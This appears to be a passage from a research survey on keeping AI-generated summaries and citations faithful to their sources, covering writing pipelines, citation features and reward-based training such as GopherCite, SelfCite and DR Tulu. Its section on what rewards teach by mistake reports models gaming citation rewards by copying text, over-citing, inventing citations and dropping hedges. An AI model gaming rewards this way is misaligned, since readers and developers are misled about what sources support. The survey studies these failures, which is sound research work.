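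Abstracts tend to make stronger claims than discussions, so Thelwall suggests that developers may need safeguards for systems that read only abstracts. Developers could require a system that has the full paper to select at least one passage from the discussion or the limitations.

The output stayed fluent in these tests, partly because the model could see its earlier sentences. When the researchers hid them, about 30% of 113 sentences fitted less well with the preceding text. The procedure is slower and takes more computing than writing everything at once. News summaries were better supported, as measured by the verifier, when all three steps were separate (79.5%) than when two were merged (72.8%), but they overlapped less with human-written summaries. All these results come from an early Gemini model. The annotators judged only whether support was complete, so the study can't show whether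 selecting passages first preserves hedges.

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), which describes an entry in an annual evaluation of search systems, takes the idea further. A model extracts single facts of at most 22 words, each with the evidence that contains it. The writing model then turns each fact into one sentence, using only the citations attached to that fact, and may not merge facts. This should prevent the common fault of combining two sources in one sentence and citing only one. But the extracted fact is already a restatement, so it can make a stronger claim than the source does. The dulaglutide conclusion has 43 words, and a model that has to divide it could easily put the result in one fact and the 26 weeks in another. Writing one sentence per fact also tends to produce choppy text.

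### Citing the exact passage

A citation can point to a specific sentence, so the reader doesn't have to search the whole document. Anthropic's Citations, a feature that developers can switch on for Claude, divides the supplied documents into sentences and links claims in the answer to the sentences they are based on. Citations copies the cited words directly from the document, so the model can't alter them.

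An exact citation shows where a claim is supposed to come from, but the claim can still be stronger than the cited words. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a paper on using a small model with accident investigation reports, distinguishes finding a quotation word for word in a report, which shows that it can be traced, from assessing whether it supports a causal interpretation. A model may quote the right passage and reverse the relation it describes. The clinical claims in *Verifiable by Construction* often had this problem, even though each came with an exact quotation.

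Errors are easier to see when the source's wording is beside the summary's. A reader needs only a second to notice that "may be present" has become "is present", but probably won't search a 20-page paper for the original phrase.

### Checking and revising the draft

Another approach is to write freely and correct the text afterwards. RARR, an early example that Luyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, writes questions about a finished text, searches for pages that answer them, and edits the text where it disagrees with the pages, changing as little as possible. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that finding support after writing is difficult because each part of the answer has to be matched with the right snippets, and the number of possible combinations quickly becomes very large.

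Newer systems check their drafts against material they have already collected. *Nomad* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that drafts each section from a database of citations, then audits the citations and refines the draft repeatedly. If the system has found no evidence for a claim, it leaves the claim uncited. This is more honest than citing an irrelevant page, provided readers know what a missing citation means. Each report's short summary must include the most important qualification, but the system writes the summary from an outline without going back to the raw evidence. It is therefore unlikely to restore a qualification missing from the outline.

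The test by Chen and colleagues suggests that a general check for support is likely to miss most strengthened claims. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates systematic reviews of research, instead scans its draft for 12 specific patterns of overstatement. These include causal verbs for results that were not randomized, conclusions about people outside the study, claims of superiority over treatments nobody compared, and long-term conclusions from short follow-up. It would flag "long-term survival benefit" if the data covered only 12 months.

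Filtering out a fixed list of phrases can work where instructions fail. Chen and colleagues needed a model to lengthen some of their test sentences without changing the claim, but it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch of 46 sentences, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of them. Three revisions of the instructions did not solve the problem. A program that rejected any sentence containing a listed phrase reduced the share to 11%.

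The same kind of program could compare the hedges in a cited passage with those in the summary, and send the sentence back if only the passage has one. It would raise false alarms when the hedge belongs to a different claim. It would also miss changes such as "we show" becoming "our analysis proves", where neither version contains a hedge. Belem and colleagues note that earlier research found that hedges capture only part of the certainty a text expresses. They suggest having a model write several versions and rejecting those that change the source's certainty, but they did not test this.

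Revision can also make a report worse. Chaganti's repaired reports were better supported but cited fewer of the papers they should have covered. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found deep research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns. Sending back one sentence with its source passage therefore seems safer than asking for a new version of the whole report. A guard that is guaranteed to catch a given share of errors can help choose which sentences to send back, as long as its creators calibrated it on claims that were made stronger than their sources.

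### Recording the limits first

The patterns in *meta-pipe*'s list could also serve as a form for the model to fill in and then write from. For each finding, it would record who was studied, what the comparison was, how long the study lasted and how certain the authors were. Nobody appears to have tested whether this keeps summaries closer to their sources. The nearest evidence is Kwon's experiment, in which models kept uncertainty more often when a note gave it its own labeled field.

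The instructions that Singha Roy and colleagues use to detect overstatement suggest two useful rules for such a form. The first is to treat a limitation or condition stated in a claim as part of that claim, not as a comment that can be set aside. The second is to collect supporting and opposing evidence in separate passes. Otherwise, a model that has just gathered support for a conclusion might overlook a limit ten pages later.

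For the dulaglutide trial, the completed form would look like this. The last column shows what remained in the sentence by Llama 3.3.

| Item | Record | Llama 3.3's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 154 youths with type 2 diabetes and a high body-mass index | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Treatment | Dulaglutide, 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week | Dulaglutide |
| Comparison | Placebo | None |
| Period | Through 26 weeks | None |
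| Results | Better blood sugar control, no effect on body-mass index | "Effective and safe" for blood sugar control |
| Certainty | Firm, about this trial | Firm, about the drug in general |

A first draft from this form might read: "In a 26-week trial of 154 youths with type 2 diabetes and a high body-mass index, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo, and body-mass index did not change."

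The sentence reads well but has two errors. The trial continued after week 26, when everyone received the drug, so it was not a 26-week trial. And the investigators found that the drug had no effect on body-mass index, which differs from saying that the index did not change, since it could have risen or fallen equally in both groups. Comparing the draft with the form item by item should reveal both errors, and the corrected sentence would be:

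"In a trial of 154 youths with type 2 diabetes and a high body-mass index, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks, but it had no effect on body-mass index."

At 42 words, this is more than twice as long as Llama's sentence and about as long as the conclusion it summarizes. It does include the number of participants and their high body-mass index, which the conclusion leaves out. A reader who wants less detail could have this instead:

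"In youths with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks."

That version has 16 words, two fewer than Llama's. It leaves out the doses and the result for body-mass index but keeps the comparison, the period and the past tense, so it claims no more than the investigators did. A summary can stay within its source without getting longer if the writer cuts other details before the words that limit the claim.

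## Can models be trained to stay within their sources?

A user has to repeat an instruction with every request, and the longer writing procedures require extra computation for every report. Training could instead make a model stay within its sources by default. Most attempts so far reward a model when its citations support its sentences.

### Learning to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answers a question and then quotes a web page in support. When writing the quotation, the model can use only words that continue an exact passage on the page, so the quotation is always verbatim.

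Paid raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward, to train GopherCite to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

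Reinforcement learning raised the share of first answers that were both plausible and supported from 50% to 61% on factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on questions that ask for an explanation. These gains are uncertain because there were only 115 questions of the first kind and 121 of the second. Having the model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score helped more, bringing the shares to 80% and 67%. The 80% came from a version trained without reinforcement learning.

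The reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, so GopherCite would lose no reward if it left out a next sentence that limited the finding to adults. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite can pick misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. Its answers were also no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models.

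### Scoring each sentence and citation

GopherCite's reward was a single score for the whole answer, which doesn't show the model which sentence was bad. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, scored the parts separately. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then used three rewards:

- The answer gains 0.2 for each key fact it includes from a list prepared for the question, and loses 0.2 for each one it misses.
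- A sentence gains 0.2 if its cited passages together support it, and loses 0.2 if they don't.
- A citation gains 0.2 if it helps support its sentence, and loses 0.2 if it doesn't.

An entailment classifier judges support. Suppose an answer has three sentences and includes two of three listed facts.

| Part of the answer | Facts | Support | Citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1: supported, one useful citation | | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
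| Sentence 2: supported, one useful citation and one irrelevant | | +0.2 | +0.2 − 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sentence 3: unsupported, one irrelevant citation | | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Whole answer | +0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 | | | +0.2 |

The total is 0.4, which doesn't show that sentence 3 should be cut. Huang and colleagues therefore attach each reward to the place where the model earned it: the end of the sentence, the closing bracket of the citation, or the end of the answer.

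They used the rewards in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model builds an answer one sentence at a time. It holds eight partial answers, writes two continuations of each, and keeps the eight with the highest totals. The best finished answer becomes a training example. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the token (a word or part of a word) $a_t$ at position $t$ is

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid g_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid g_t)},$$

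where $R_t$ is the sum of any rewards attached at that position and $g_t$ is the text so far. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behavior, and $\beta$ sets its size.

The table gives percentages for two sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains mostly questions that call for explanations. The last two rows show results for rejection sampling combined with reinforcement learning.

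| Model | ASQA: key facts | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | ELI5: key facts | ELI5: citation recall | ELI5: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 after imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| With one reward per answer | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
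| With separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Separate rewards clearly helped, mostly on ELI5. But the rewards and the test scores both came from ALCE's automatic evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to write text that passes the evaluation's classifier.

Huang and colleagues also read the trained model's answers to 30 questions. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model distorted its sources by misreading a passage or combining passages wrongly. In six it cited an irrelevant passage, and in one it mixed up the passage numbers.

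### A reward that needs no labels

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test a citation without any outside judge. They change the document and see how the model's own probabilities respond. Let $C$ be the whole document, $E$ the cited sentences and $r$ the statement the model has written. If the citation is necessary, deleting $E$ should make the statement less probable:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

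If the citation is sufficient, the statement should stay probable when the model sees only $E$:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

The reward is the sum, in which the terms for the whole document cancel:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.20 given the whole document. Real sentences have far lower probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

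| What the model cites | Probability without the cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right sentence | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.39 | −0.22 | 1.16 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| The entire document | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The last row shows that citing everything earns the most, which is a weakness. The researchers therefore exclude any set of citations longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

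The researchers started with LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite on labeled examples. For each statement, the model proposed ten sets of citations, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. In one summary of a government report on privacy, the original citation missed a relevant sentence and included an irrelevant one. Its reward was 0.547, compared with 0.578 for the corrected version. Across five tasks, this selection raised the citation F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5, with GPT-4o as the judge. Preference training on the selected citations raised the score to 77.9 without the need to compare candidates at answer time, and combining training with selection raised it to 79.1. A version that started without the labeled examples improved from 65.7 to 71.5.

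SelfCite improves citations but doesn't correct statements, because the two answers in each preference-training pair contain the same statements with different citations. If a page says that a drug "may reduce" pain and the model writes that it "reduces" pain, citing the page's sentence still earns a high reward, because that sentence made the model's statement probable. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, SelfCite rewards the model for citing text it relied on, whether or not that text supports what it wrote.

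### Training deep research systems

Recent work applies citation rewards to models that search the web and write reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. During training, another model compares several answers to the same question and adds new criteria, including penalties for bad habits. A smaller reward covers citations. For each claim, a judge rates support $r$ as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0, and relevance $p$ as 1 or 0. The claim's score is

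$$f = \frac{2rp}{r + p},$$

or 0 if both are 0. A claim with a relevant citation and only partial support scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 = 0.67$. A sentence that overstates its source can therefore earn two-thirds of the credit even when the judge notices.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start from the evidence instead. They collect documents on a topic, then derive both the question and its rubric from them. Citation quality has a weight of 20% in the reward. Their comparison on questions about scientific literature gives these percentages:

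| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with search, no further training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu, after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric, after imitation | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed procedure using Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 |

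Both small models improved a lot and scored higher than OpenAI's system. However, DR Tulu cites short excerpts while commercial systems usually link to whole pages, which may affect the comparison. Ai2 ScholarQA scored highest with a fixed writing procedure and a stronger model, so training isn't the only way to get good citations.

The citation reward may have contributed little to the improvement. When Shao and colleagues split one training run in two and turned off the citation reward in one branch, the branches performed about equally well. The researchers conclude that the rubrics drove the improvement. But the branches shared their earlier training, so the model might have learned what it could from the citation reward before the split.

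*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also found a benefit from rewards that take citations into account. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained with these rewards scored 42.0 on a test of research reports, compared with 39.3 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The test measures report quality, so the higher score doesn't show whether the citations supported more of the text.

### What rewards can teach by mistake

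A model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. If the reward is for statements that the sources support, copying is an easy way to earn it, because every sentence supports itself. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that training on such rewards produces copying, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. Huang and colleagues noticed that their model's answers followed the passages' wording more closely after training, though they don't report by how much. Shao and colleagues cite copying as one habit that their changing rubrics can penalize.

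Penalizing a model for copying could make it misstate how certain its sources are more often, because it would paraphrase more and lose hedges that copying tends to keep.

A model could also stick to claims that are easy to support. DR Tulu's citation reward gives full marks to an uncited claim that needs no citation, so it falls to the rubrics to discourage empty sentences. Huang and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the reward for key facts. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 61.3% to 62.9%, but the share of key facts in the answers fell from 11.9% to 11.2%, even though the answers were no shorter. The change is small, and they don't report what replaced the missing facts.

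Citing too much is a well-documented problem. SelfCite selects citations that are slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text instead of better text. On one set of questions, citation precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%, while the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) uses two blunter rules, a limit of 12 citations per paragraph and a citation score of zero if any citation is invented.

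Training is riskier when the reward is given without checking the source. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), rewarding a legal model for producing citations increased them about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. The most frequent case name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times and looked like a memorized pattern. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that a preference model trained only on the surface features of citations favored answers with more citations.

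Nobody appears to have measured whether citation rewards teach models to delete hedges. The incentive to keep a hedge is certainly weak. Suppose a checker accepts every properly hedged sentence and catches 21% of deletions, the rate at which Chen and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts. With Huang and colleagues' weights, a sentence without its hedge would earn an average support reward of

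$$0.79 \times 0.2 - 0.21 \times 0.2 = 0.116,$$

compared with 0.2 for the faithful version. Keeping the hedge still pays slightly better, but a second reward that favors plain wording could outweigh the difference.

Rubrics might not help with dropped hedges either. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on 750 reports paired with corrupted copies, and the rubrics scored the original higher in 94% of pairs. But each corrupted copy contained three to five factual errors, such as changed names, dates or negations. A single missing "may" would be much harder to notice.

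### Training for certainty and scope

No published training method seems to aim directly at preserving certainty or scope. Belem and colleagues propose two approaches but did not test them. Developers could train a model on rewrites that keep the source's certainty, or use preference training or reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing it. Using their measure $\delta$ for the change in certainty, a simple version of such a reward might be

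$$R = R_{\text{support}} - \lambda \, |\delta(x_o, x_M)|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The absolute value is important, since a penalty only for added certainty would encourage a model to hedge everything.

The reward would need a good judge of certainty. Belem and colleagues used one whose ratings match readers' only moderately, so a model trained with it for long would probably learn the judge's mistakes too.

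Good training examples would also be hard to produce. The easiest way to make a bad example is to automatically delete the hedges from a faithful summary, but an experiment by Chuang and colleagues suggests that training on such artificial errors could make a model worse. They trained a model to prefer its original citations to randomly shifted ones, and its F1 score on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to about 42. They attribute the drop to random shifts not resembling the errors a model actually makes. Pairing summaries in which a model really did strengthen a claim with corrected versions would probably work better. The pairs could also include summaries that turned a result about one group of patients into a general claim.

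### What developers measure

Developers would also need a way to test whether such training worked. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is close to such a test. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as a test of whether long answers stay accurate to a document supplied with the request. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, reports that the test has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Three models from different companies judge first whether a response is eligible and then whether the document supports it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader, scored 83.6%.

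*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version, which has newer judges but the same requests. The people who wrote those requests were told to avoid any that needed expert knowledge or required interpreting the author's intent. That makes the judging more reliable, but it probably excludes many of the cases where scope and certainty matter most, such as explaining to a doctor how far a trial's result applies. A grounding score also combines every kind of unsupported statement, so a model could improve its score by inventing fewer facts while turning "may" into "is" as often as before.
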